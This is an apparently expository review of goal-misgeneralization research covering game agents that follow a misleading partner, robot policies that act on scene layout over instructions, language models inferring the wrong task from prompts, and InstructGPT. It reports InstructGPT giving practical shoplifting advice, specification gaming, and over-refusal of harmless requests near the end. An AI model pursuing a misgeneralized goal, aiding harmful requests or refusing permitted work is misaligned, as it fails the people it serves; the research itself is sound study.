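Shah and colleagues plot the agent's scores by type of partner and say that it does far worse with the anti-expert than a random policy would. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1, because it would seldom enter a sphere.

In a flat world 32 metres wide with five spheres, the expert bot averaged 23.5 points, which means it made about that many visits. A partner that made as many visits, all wrong after the first, would score roughly -21.5, and an agent following it closely would score nearly as low. The actual result depends on the distances between spheres and on how closely the agent follows.

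The flipped view produced the capability failure described in the first section. An agent stuck in one place enters few spheres, so it loses few points. The agent that follows the anti-expert still gets around obstacles and reaches sphere after sphere, losing a point at each one, so it does worse than no agent at all.

"Follow the partner" doesn't quite describe what the agent learned either, since it repeats the wrong route after the partner has gone. Shah and colleagues' description, "imitate the demonstration", fits better. This repetition also rules out a simple habit of moving towards the nearest other player. The tests don't show whether the agent remembers a path through the world or a sequence of colours. The team suggests moving the spheres when the partner disappears to find out.

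### How much the penalties give away

Shah and colleagues note that the agent could in principle have realized it was visiting the wrong spheres, because it receives its past reward. The penalties contain enough information to work out the correct order. Suppose the correct circuit is A-B-C-D-E and the partner visits A, C, E, B and D, so that every step after the first is wrong. Each penalty shows that two spheres are not neighbours in the correct circuit.

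| Sphere | Reward | What an ideal observer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Nothing, because the first sphere always pays |
| C | -1 | A and C are not neighbours |
| E | -1 | C and E are not neighbours, so C lies between B and D |
| B | -1 | B and E are not neighbours, so E lies between A and D |

Only the circuit A-B-C-D-E fits these facts. An ideal agent could therefore stop following the partner after three penalties and make no more mistakes. With four spheres, a single penalty would be enough, because each sphere has only one non-neighbour.

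This sets the case apart from CoinRun, where the agent got no sign of its mistake until the episode was over. The trained network may still have been unable to make the inference, which takes reasoning that its training never required while a partner was in view. But the agent only had to stop entering spheres to avoid most of the damage, even if it never found the right order.

Some weak evidence suggests that the network does register penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues found one unit in the agent's memory that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere. A penalty weakened this activity when the agent was alone, but not when the partner was present. They suspect that the unit tracks expected reward, in which case the agent may go on expecting reward as long as it has someone to follow. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single unit and a few plotted episodes.

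### Rival explanations

The team considers the agent's behaviour unsurprising because it had only met near-perfect experts in training. No published test result contradicts this explanation. It is also compatible with calling the behaviour goal misgeneralization, because it describes how the training data came to fit two goals. A partner in training was always worth following, and stopping to check would only have lost the agent time.

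A more serious objection is that the agent can't find the order alone, since it failed when it had no partner. Shah and colleagues' definition requires an agent to have the capabilities that the intended goal calls for. If this agent can't explore, its failure with an anti-expert from the start might be partly a capability failure. The small-world agent learned to experiment, which suggests that more training could supply the missing skill, but that was a different agent on an easier task. Nobody appears to have checked whether quick tuning would be enough for the agent in these tests.

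This objection applies much less to the episode in which the partner turned bad halfway. By then, the agent had followed a correct demonstration for 900 steps. In other tests, it remembered such a demonstration and kept scoring well for several further stretches of 900 steps after the expert left. It could therefore have continued with the order it had just learned, without exploring, but it followed the partner instead. This is the best evidence that the agent had the required skill and used it for something else.

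It is still only one episode, and the journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), drops it from the figure that shows the other three. The agent might also have forgotten the correct order once it saw a new one. Hiding the partner again after the wrong demonstration would test this. If the agent went back to the first order, it must have remembered it all along.

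The effect of the auxiliary loss is harder to assess. It trains the network to predict where the partner is, which the agent could do just as well while walking away. The agent trains on recorded actions, so the loss probably doesn't push it directly towards the partner. But the loss makes the partner prominent in the agent's memory, and no agent in these experiments learned to follow without the loss. It may have made "do what the partner does" easier to learn than a rule that also takes penalties into account.

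The published comparison can't show whether the loss causes this behavior, because the agents trained without it never learned the task and so had no tendency to follow. Bhoopchand and colleagues think the loss might be unnecessary in a simpler world or with a stronger learning algorithm. Researchers could then pair an agent that learned to follow under those conditions with an anti-expert. If it followed just as persistently, the loss would not be the cause.

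### Training with less reliable partners

Both versions of the paper propose to remedy this by training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones that pursue other objectives. The agent should then learn to choose whom to copy and when to explore for itself. Neither version tests this. Shah and colleagues repeat the proposal for this agent but do not report testing it, although more varied training did prevent the failure in their CoinRun and Monster Gridworld experiments.

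The team did test some variation in the partner without retraining the agent. The agent coped with a range of speeds. It had never trained with a noisy partner, yet it could still succeed by following when 50% of the bot's movement was noise, although it remembered the route reliably only up to about 30%. These results show that the agent can learn from a clumsy demonstration. They don't show whether it would reject a bad one, because the noisy bot was still heading for the spheres in the right order.

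Including misleading partners in training would probably have a strong effect. By the earlier estimate, an agent that always follows an anti-expert ends an episode on about -21.5, while one that leaves after three penalties could reach about 17.5. If one partner in ten were an anti-expert, blind following would lower the average score by about 4 points per episode, or 17% of what the better policy earns. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels reduced the agent's reward by only about 1% and still changed its behaviour. Even an agent that never learned to explore would gain by keeping away from the spheres after a penalty.

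The remedy could also teach the agent a new proxy. If all the unreliable partners in training moved jerkily, the agent could learn to distrust jerky movement instead of responding to its own penalties. It would then still follow an anti-expert that moved smoothly. To prevent this, the designers would have to make good and bad partners look and move alike, so that the agent could tell them apart only by the reward.

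## Robot policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Unlike game agents, which learn from a reward, robot arms that follow written instructions mostly learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times, and training adjusts a neural network until its output matches the recorded movements.

Researchers call current policies of this kind vision-language-action models (VLAs). Most start from a model already trained on large amounts of images and text. The network receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the coke", and it outputs a short sequence of arm movements. The robot carries these out, takes new images and repeats the process. Each demonstration therefore contains the camera images, the instruction and the movements the person made.

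### How an instruction becomes redundant

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on two sets of demonstrations with a real robot. In one set, the camera was always at viewpoint A and the instruction was always C. In the other, the camera was at viewpoint B and the instruction was D. Two different rules fit this data perfectly:

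| Situation | Rule "follow the instruction" | Rule "follow the viewpoint" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: viewpoint A, instruction C | Task C | Task C |
| Training: viewpoint B, instruction D | Task D | Task D |
| Test: viewpoint A, instruction D | Task D | Task C |

In the test, the robot carried out task C. The viewpoint had been enough to predict every movement in training, so the policy could ignore the instruction without making any errors.

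Xing and colleagues measure this kind of redundancy with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large sets of demonstrations that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it equals

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each set. With one task and one viewpoint per set, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each set, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I}$ falls to 1/3.

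Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within each set weakens the shortcut. That seems only partly right, because the viewpoint still identifies which set a demonstration came from and so rules out half of the eight tasks. If each set combines its tasks and viewpoints independently, the correlation disappears completely once the two sets have either the same tasks or the same viewpoints, in the same proportions. Xing and colleagues also recommend such overlap. Large robot datasets mostly lack it because different laboratories recorded the parts separately. When three policies trained on one of these datasets were told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a coke can, a task from a different part of the data.

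### Taking the instruction away

One way to test whether instructions are redundant is to train a policy without them. *LangForce* (2026) reports that such a policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions.

Most other tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, while in the other groups the layout usually identifies the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took policies that had been trained with instructions and tested them without any. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, the successor to π0. On the Goal tasks, both scored about 10%, the score a policy would get by always doing the same one of the ten.

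Success without an instruction is not in itself a sign of a wrong goal, because the scene determined the task. Detecting a wrong goal requires a case where the instruction and the scene point to different tasks, and many robustness tests don't include such a case. For example, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success when the benchmark LIBERO-Plus rewords the instructions, but the required task stays the same, so a policy that ignored the instructions could also pass.

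### Changing the instruction in simulation

Fang and colleagues kept LIBERO's layouts but gave the policies new instructions that could be carried out in the same scene. They ran 50 trials on each of 50 new tasks. They recorded how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the task it had learned for that scene.

| Model | Success on the original LIBERO tasks | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
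|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the best evidence from simulation of goal misgeneralization in robots, because it includes only completed tasks. A low success rate alone could be due to missed grasps.

The policies may still have lacked the skill for the new tasks, some of which involved objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues partly tested this by removing the object the robot had learned to pick up from tasks that named a former background object. With the same instructions, π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So it had the skill for many of the tasks it had failed, although removing an object also leaves fewer wrong things to grasp.

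Two earlier benchmarks support the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and success fell nearly to zero. They saw in recordings that the policies still tended to go for the original object, but their main discussion of the test gives no count.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that picks up the salad dressing even when the instruction is a meaningless string of letters. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the object, the arm closed on air where the bottle usually stood. Grasping air completes no task, so that is a capability failure. The other two cases are hard to classify because there is no correct action, except perhaps to stop, when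 the instruction is nonsense or the object is missing.

A coding error also affected the LIBERO-PRO results for changed tasks. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the released code gave the policy the old instruction but scored it on the new task. A policy that followed instructions perfectly would have failed. The maintainers have acknowledged the problem. With the error corrected, π0.5 still succeeded on only 11% to 53% of the changed tasks, depending on the group, with 500 trials in each.

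### What the arm did instead

Chen and colleagues also watched 381 simulated runs in which they had changed the instruction or the scene, and labelled what π0.5 did. It followed the original task, another task from training or a mixture of the two in 69% of the runs. It did what the change required, at least approximately, in 27%, and did nothing coherent in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them.

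| Change | Runs | Behaviour of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target swaps places with another object | 30 | 25 stuck to the original behaviour, 3 were correct |
| Target moves 10 cm | 30 | 25 were correct |
| Objects swap places and the wrong one moves 10 cm | 9 | All 9 picked up the wrong object at its new position |
| Instruction names a new destination | 30 | All 30 followed the old placement |
| Several parts of a Goal instruction change | 30 | 21 did another learned task, 7 the original one |

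In the nine runs with both changes, the arm adjusted to the object's new position, so it was not replaying fixed movements. It used working visual skills to fetch whatever stood roughly where the target used to be, much as the game agents ran to the coin's old location.

The 69% figure overstates how often the robot competently completed a wrong task, because the label includes approximate matches. It also depends on which changes the researchers chose to test. But for the new destinations, the simulator confirmed that π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of the 30 runs.

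Fang and colleagues argue that the policy neglects the instruction in favour of visual cues. Chen and colleagues argue that it uses the instruction to select the most similar task it already knows. The 21 switches to another learned task in the Goal runs fit Chen and colleagues' explanation, since the scene had not changed and only the wording could have caused them.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different training data. In the Goal group, the policy needed the instruction to tell the ten tasks apart, but it only had to recognize ten familiar sentences. In the other groups, it could often succeed without using the instruction.

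Chen and colleagues tested whether the policy's internal state affects its choice of target. In 200 runs, they replaced the network's internal summary of the images and instruction with the summary from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of these runs, and in none of 200 runs without the replacement. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the substituted summary showed an outdated view of the scene. Since the summary mixes images and words, this experiment can't show which of them determined the target.

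### Evidence from real robots

Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 for a real Franka arm. In most scenes, the training data contained 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration each of two others. They then gave the robot each instruction 10 times. The table shows some of the results for the rarely demonstrated tasks.

| Instruction | Attempted the requested task | Did instead |
|---|---|---|
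| Pick up the cup on the left | 2 times, 1 success | Picked up the middle cup 8 times |
| Pick up the cup on the right | 3 times, 3 successes | Picked up the middle cup 7 times |
| Put the apple on the tray | 2 times, 2 successes | Put the apple and then the banana on the tray 8 times |
| Pick up the mustard | 6 times, 3 successes | Picked up the tape 3 times, failed to pick up the Pringles once |
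| Pick up the fanta | 9 times, 6 successes | Picked up the coke once |
| Put the cup in the basket | 10 times, 2 successes | Nothing else |

The middle cup and the apple followed by the banana were the usual tasks in their scenes. Whenever the robot did one of them instead of the instructed task, it succeeded, so these are clear cases of a wrong goal. The basket is a clear case of missing skill, because the robot attempted the right task in all eight failures. Judged by success rate alone, the basket (2 in 10) would have looked almost as much like goal misgeneralization as the left cup (1 in 10).

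Ten trials per instruction are too few to give precise rates, but the contrast between scenes is large. The robot nearly always went for the correct can of soda, so it could use the instruction at least sometimes. It had much more trouble when the instruction specified the left or right cup among three identical ones.

Chen and colleagues used a different real arm, a UR5e, and trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations with every object in a fixed place. The policy succeeded in all 40 trials with the original layout and in 3 of 40 when the objects and the box were in new positions. These success rates count partial grasps as failures, so the drop could reflect lost skill as much as a wrong goal.

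### Correct feedback without a reward

Imitation learning has no reward function for judging the robot's new behaviour. The standard, as in the flight-booking example, is what the demonstrator would have done in the same situation. A demonstrator who was asked for the left cup would have picked it up, so the demonstrations were correct but mostly did not cover this case.

The training score also measures less than a reward would. It compares the policy's movements with the recorded ones in situations the demonstrator reached, but doesn't measure where the policy's own actions lead. A policy can have a low error on recorded data and still perform poorly when it acts, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*.

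This failure is causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the problem years before current vision-language-action models (VLAs). According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), that paper considers an imitator that sees everything the expert saw but doesn't know which parts the expert acted on. In the robot tests, the demonstrator acted on the instruction, but the policy could rely on the scene's layout instead.

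Causal confusion often produces incompetence rather than a wrong goal. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that rely on their previous action. Such a self-driving car might stay stopped after the light turns green, because stopped cars in the recordings it learned from usually stayed stopped a moment later. The 2019 paper tested its remedy only in simplified settings. Later approaches include *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people looked to direct the imitator's attention to the relevant parts of the image.

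Adding a reward doesn't solve the problem if the training scenes stay the same. Chen and colleagues trained a fine-tuned π0.5 further with reinforcement learning, using a correct reward for success on the original instructions and layouts. Its success rate on swapped positions and changed tasks stayed within 4 percentage points of its earlier level in every group. They ran this only once, for 40 rounds of training, but the result is what one would expect if the cause were situations missing from the training data.

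### More data or more varied data

More demonstrations of the same kind didn't help either. When Chen and colleagues increased the simulated training data from 25% to 100% of the original set, success rates on swapped positions and changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below those on the familiar tasks.

Varied demonstrations worked much better. For the UR5e, Chen and colleagues kept the total at 400 demonstrations but spread them over four mirrored layouts, so that the same instruction required a different reach in each. Success in new positions rose from 3 to 30 of 40 trials, and to 35 when each training update also included the same task in two different layouts. In simulation, the full method made the failure less common but did not eliminate it. Average success rose from 36% to 59% on swapped positions, but only from 21% to 28% on changed tasks.

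The policy must also be able to distinguish scenes that require different actions. Chen and colleagues mirrored one group of simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movements but kept the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without new demonstrations. Their method predicts the movements with the instruction, $a_{\text{with}}$, and from the images alone, $a_{\text{without}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

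$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

They set $\omega$ to 1.5 for π0.5. The stronger version of the method, which uses a separate network for the prediction from images alone, reduced completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2% but raised success on the new task only from 13.2% to 21.7%. So in most of the cases where the method stopped the robot from completing the old task, the robot completed neither task.

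More varied training data corrected the policy's errors only for the parts of the instruction that the data varied. After training on the mirrored layouts, π0.5 completed the old placement in 3 of 30 simulated runs where the instruction gave a new destination, down from 29. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, it usually still picked up the black bowl. Every instruction in that group of tasks had named the same bowl, so the policy had never needed to use that word.

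## Language models that infer the wrong task from a prompt

A language model can infer a task from its prompt alone. In few-shot prompting, a person writes several solved examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the text. The model's weights don't change, so what it infers lasts only while the examples remain in its input. The examples function like training data. As with the robot demonstrations, they can all be correct and still fit more than one task.

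### Needless questions from Gopher

Shah and colleagues tested this with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. Their prompt contained ten short dialogues. In each, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as 8 - *j* + *k*. The computer asks for *j*, then for *k*, and then gives the answer.

The test expressions had between zero and three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 prompts and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question ("What's ...") or an answer ("The answer is ..."). With one or three unknowns, Gopher generated questions about the missing values and then gave an answer. With no unknowns, it still generated a question before answering. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", and when the person replied "6", it output 8.

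The table shows how many questions three possible rules would lead to. All three fit the ten examples.

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two (the examples) | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once per unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask twice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask once per unknown, but at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour matches the last rule. The examples alone didn't exclude that rule, but the opening of the prompt did, because it described a computer that asks for any unknown values and "provides the value of the expression when the values of all variables are known." Gopher could still do the arithmetic. Its final answer is right in all three of the randomly sampled dialogues that Shah and colleagues print for expressions without unknowns.

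Gopher seems to have kept track of the unknowns and also learned that the first reply is always a question. This second, shallow heuristic could explain the needless question, since Gopher was trained to predict text and the line after "Evaluate" was a question in every example. But it can't explain why Gopher produced the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns.

Shah and colleagues' definition covers learning from a prompt, so Gopher's error can count as goal misgeneralization and not only as a misread input, even though nobody trained the model on this task. Applying the definition to prompts makes one part of it less clear, however. Rewording a prompt is one of their ways to check whether a model has a capability, but here it would also change the training data. The wrong goal also disappears with the prompt, whereas a game agent's stays in its weights.

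### Demonstrations that fit two rules

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) wrote prompts whose examples fit two rules equally well. Each sentence had two features, such as the kind of subject and the kind of place. For example, a prompt might label "The bear is in the meadow" X and "The researcher is in the museum" Y. The label X could mean that the subject is an animal or that the place is outdoors. A sentence about a bear in a museum would be labeled X under the first rule and Y under the second.

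In one experiment, each prompt had two such examples and an instruction. When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected when the prompt doesn't determine the rule, except that people scored 100% on a task about negation. They apparently share a default rule for that task that the models lacked.

When the instruction named the category, people were almost perfect. Two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including davinci, which is large but wasn't trained with human feedback, and smaller models that were. Using the instruction well therefore required both large size and training with human feedback.

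In a second experiment, models and people had to work out the rule from up to 20 labelled examples. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the human participants but fell well short of an ideal learner that applies the right rule as soon as the examples rule out the alternatives. Size alone didn't improve performance, since the smaller model curie reliably beat davinci.

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of their six tasks. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance. This suggests that a model can learn to look for the evidence that separates two rules, but only when the training data requires it.

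These experiments measured whether a model finds the right rule when the prompt allows only one. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, also measured which rule a model prefers when the prompt allows more than one. They gave davinci and text-davinci-002 16 examples that fit two rules, then tested them on 1,200 items for which the two rules gave different answers. In one prompt, the examples were positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, and both models strongly tended to go by sentiment rather than topic.

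The models differed more on a task with pairs of sentences, where the usual question is whether the first sentence implies the second. The table shows how often each model followed an alternative feature instead. Random answers would give 50%, and a lower figure means that the model leaned towards the usual task. The last two columns show the results for text-davinci-002 when Si and colleagues told it to use the alternative feature, or replaced half of the examples with ones that only this feature could explain.

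| Alternative feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 | With an instruction | With 8 of 16 examples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Genre: government or telephone | 89.1% | 39.5% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Word overlap between the sentences | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

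In the row for length, text-davinci-002 gave the usual task's answer on about 66% of the items, even when instructed to go by length. It still did so on about 60% when eight of the examples contradicted the usual task. Those examples made the prompt unambiguous, so the model was failing to use the evidence in it rather than guessing at an unclear task.

Difficulty judging length probably contributed. When Si and colleagues added a short explanation to each example, such as a remark on the sentence's length, the model followed length in 53.8% of cases, which is close to chance. But a model that only had trouble judging length should score about 50%, so the score of 34% shows that this model still tended to do the usual task.

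Si and colleagues suggest that few-shot prompting may work partly by helping a model recognize a task it already knows. Similarly, the robot policy π0.5 used a changed instruction to select a familiar task.

Instructions had almost no average effect on davinci. Those naming a usual task moved its choices 1.6 percentage points towards that task, and those naming an alternative feature moved them 2.4 points away from that feature. Neither davinci nor Gopher was trained to follow instructions, which may be why Gopher disregarded the one at the top of its prompt. All these models are several generations old, so their particular preferences are weak evidence of what current models prefer.

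### Asking, guessing or stating an assumption

Recent tests mostly use ambiguous requests from a person. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had models talk to a simulated user who had one interpretation of the request in mind. The user corrected the model if it answered under the wrong interpretation and revealed the matching preference if it asked a relevant question. The models were not told that the request was ambiguous.

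The table shows their results for factual questions. The middle columns give averages per conversation, and irrelevant questions get more weight the later they appear.

| Model and prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no guidance | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
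| GPT-5.4, told to ask when a request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4, prompt revised using past conversations | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

By default, both models usually guess instead of asking. When instructed to ask, GPT-5.4 guessed wrong much less often, but it also asked many needless questions, a bit like Gopher. The instruction helped more with chart requests, where the share of conversations with none of the three faults rose from 19.9% to 29.6%.

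Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading of a question. A model that always answers at once with a single reading can be right the first time in only one conversation per question, or 31.3% of all conversations. Without guidance, both models scored very close to that. The test treats all readings as equally likely, so a model that always chose the most natural one would score no better. The low figures in the last column therefore don't show that the models choose odd readings.

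A model can recognize that a question is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

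The title slightly overstates the result, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones without being able to tell them from clear ones. The difference between how the models judged questions and how they answered them is still large, and it resembles the behaviour of the newer models in the Microsoft study.

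A model can also say what it has assumed when it answers an ambiguous question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a small check of two open models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B, on 33 ambiguous questions. The models answered more than 94% of the time. In 45% to 54% of replies, the model named the reading it had assumed, for instance with "In the US". Another 24% to 30% gave several answers, and only 15% to 20% ignored the ambiguity. Su and Cardie would count a reply that begins "In the US" as a direct answer, so their figures probably overstate how often models guess without saying so.

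Models differ a lot in how often they ask clarifying questions. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Qwen-7B asked in fewer than 0.1% of cases. GPT-5-mini asked more often and tended to ask about items it was more likely to get wrong. When it had to answer without asking, it was right on 71% of the items that had prompted a question, compared with 91% overall. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also found large differences among agents that carry out tasks, with GPT-5.2 asking in 52% of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

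### When a wrong guess counts as a wrong goal

A guess can be wrong and still be the best choice. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a conversation as

$$R = U - C - P$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model settles on the user's meaning and 0 if not, $C$ is the cost of the words it uses, and $P$ covers penalties such as those for pointless questions. In a simplified version, one question costs $c$ and always reveals the meaning, and the most likely reading has probability $p$. Asking then earns $1 - c$ and guessing earns $p$ on average, so the model should ask only if $p < 1 - c$. If a question costs 0.1, the model should guess whenever one reading is more than 90% likely, although it will sometimes be wrong.

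*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a shared task also rarely ask about ambiguous wording. Speakers often seem to leave their wording ambiguous on purpose, to be brief.

Researchers could test whether a model's guess was reasonable by showing the same request to a group of people and recording how they interpret it. If most of them choose the model's reading, a sensible person would also make its mistake. Gopher's case doesn't need a survey, because no sensible reading of its prompt makes 6 an unknown.

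A model that guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous prompt should change course once the user explains, while one that strongly prefers another task may continue with it anyway. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the user's reading in fewer than two turns on average, out of a maximum of ten, so their wrong guesses look provisional. The older model text-davinci-002 often stuck to its usual task even after eight contrary examples, which is better evidence of a wrong goal.

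The habit of guessing what an ambiguous request means, instead of asking, could itself be a misgeneralized goal. This could happen if training rewarded clarifying questions but included so few ambiguous requests that always answering did almost as well. Su and Cardie favour another explanation, that human raters reward direct answers and so teach models not to express uncertainty. In that case the habit is closer to specification gaming, because the feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour.

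They don't test this explanation. Testing it would require the ratings from training, especially the scores raters gave to clarifying questions and to confident guesses when the request was ambiguous.

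## Released assistants that learned helpfulness more broadly than harmlessness

Companies rarely publish how raters scored an assistant's answers, but OpenAI described the process in some detail for InstructGPT, an assistant it made from its language model GPT-3.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT from human preferences in three steps. First, hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Next, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which of two answers a labeler would prefer. Finally, PPO, the algorithm that also trained the CoinRun agent, adjusted the assistant so that the reward model gave its answers higher scores.

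### An answer about shoplifting

InstructGPT was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues asked both it and GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 gave a rambling list of more questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave fluent, practical advice. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the behaviour but selected the answers at random, so the example doesn't show how often it happened.

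Shah and colleagues list this as only a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that InstructGPT's training included few harmful questions and many innocuous ones, for which informative answers were also harmless. The goal of always giving informative answers would then have fit the data as well as the intended goal of giving them only to harmless questions.

Other results in the OpenAI paper fit this account. Over 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It seems to have learned to follow instructions in general, but to be harmless mainly when instructed to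 be.

### What the labelers were told to prefer

The rival explanation is that training rewarded answers like the shoplifting advice. This is easy to miss because the main labeling instructions printed in the paper are for the final evaluation rather than training. Those instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks and count promoting illegal activity as harmful, so under them the advice should have ranked below a polite refusal.

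During training, however, labelers had to put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the shoplifting answer to that priority. They also acknowledge letting the model produce harmful answers on request, because preventing this required difficult design decisions that they left to later work.

Their data on the training prompts is inconclusive. Sensitive content appeared in 0.9% (about 115) of the prompts for the written answers and 6.9% of the prompts for the rankings. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour, so 6.9% might have been enough here if labelers had consistently preferred refusals. But "sensitive" probably covers much more than harmful requests, including political and sexual topics, so questions like the one about shoplifting may have been very rare.

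The case counts as goal misgeneralization if the labelers would have preferred a refusal to the advice, and as specification gaming otherwise. Shah and colleagues report a private exchange in which one of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the rewards were quite noisy because some labelers preferred the harmful answer and others didn't. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the case open.

Noise of this kind is plausible. Across all kinds of prompts, two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler, so many disagreements never showed up in the data. The training method also tells us what the noise would do. If a share $p$ of labelers prefer the advice to a refusal, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly gives scores $r$ with the difference

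$$r(\text{advice}) - r(\text{refusal}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is 2.2 if 90% prefer the advice, 0.4 if 60% do, and zero if they split evenly. With an even split, the reward would not have favored either answer, and behavior InstructGPT had learned from innocuous questions could have determined which one it gave. Neither explanation would then be quite right.

The reward model, not the labelers, scored the assistant's answers in the last step. The answers that labelers ranked came mostly from the model trained in the first step. If that model rarely refused, the labelers rarely had a refusal to choose, and the reward model may have learned to favour informative answers. The human feedback could then have been sound while the reward computed from it was wrong. Whether this would be goal misgeneralization depends on whether one treats the feedback or the reward as the specification.

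OpenAI could narrow the question by asking labelers to compare the advice with a refusal under the old training instructions, and by scoring both answers with the old reward model. Until someone does this, the rival explanation seems more likely, because the people who trained the model give it and because labelers who put helpfulness first had an obvious reason to prefer the advice.

A less famous example from the same paper may be a better one. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. Labelers also had to put helpfulness above truthfulness, but it's hard to see how reasons for eating socks would help anyone. By contrast, the researchers partly blame the model's excessive hedging on their instruction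 to reward humility, which would make the hedging specification gaming. They did not test either explanation.

### Refusals of harmless requests

OpenAI was already considering training its models to refuse some instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that such models might over-generalize and refuse harmless ones, an error now known as over-refusal. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because most of the requests about killing in its training were harmful.

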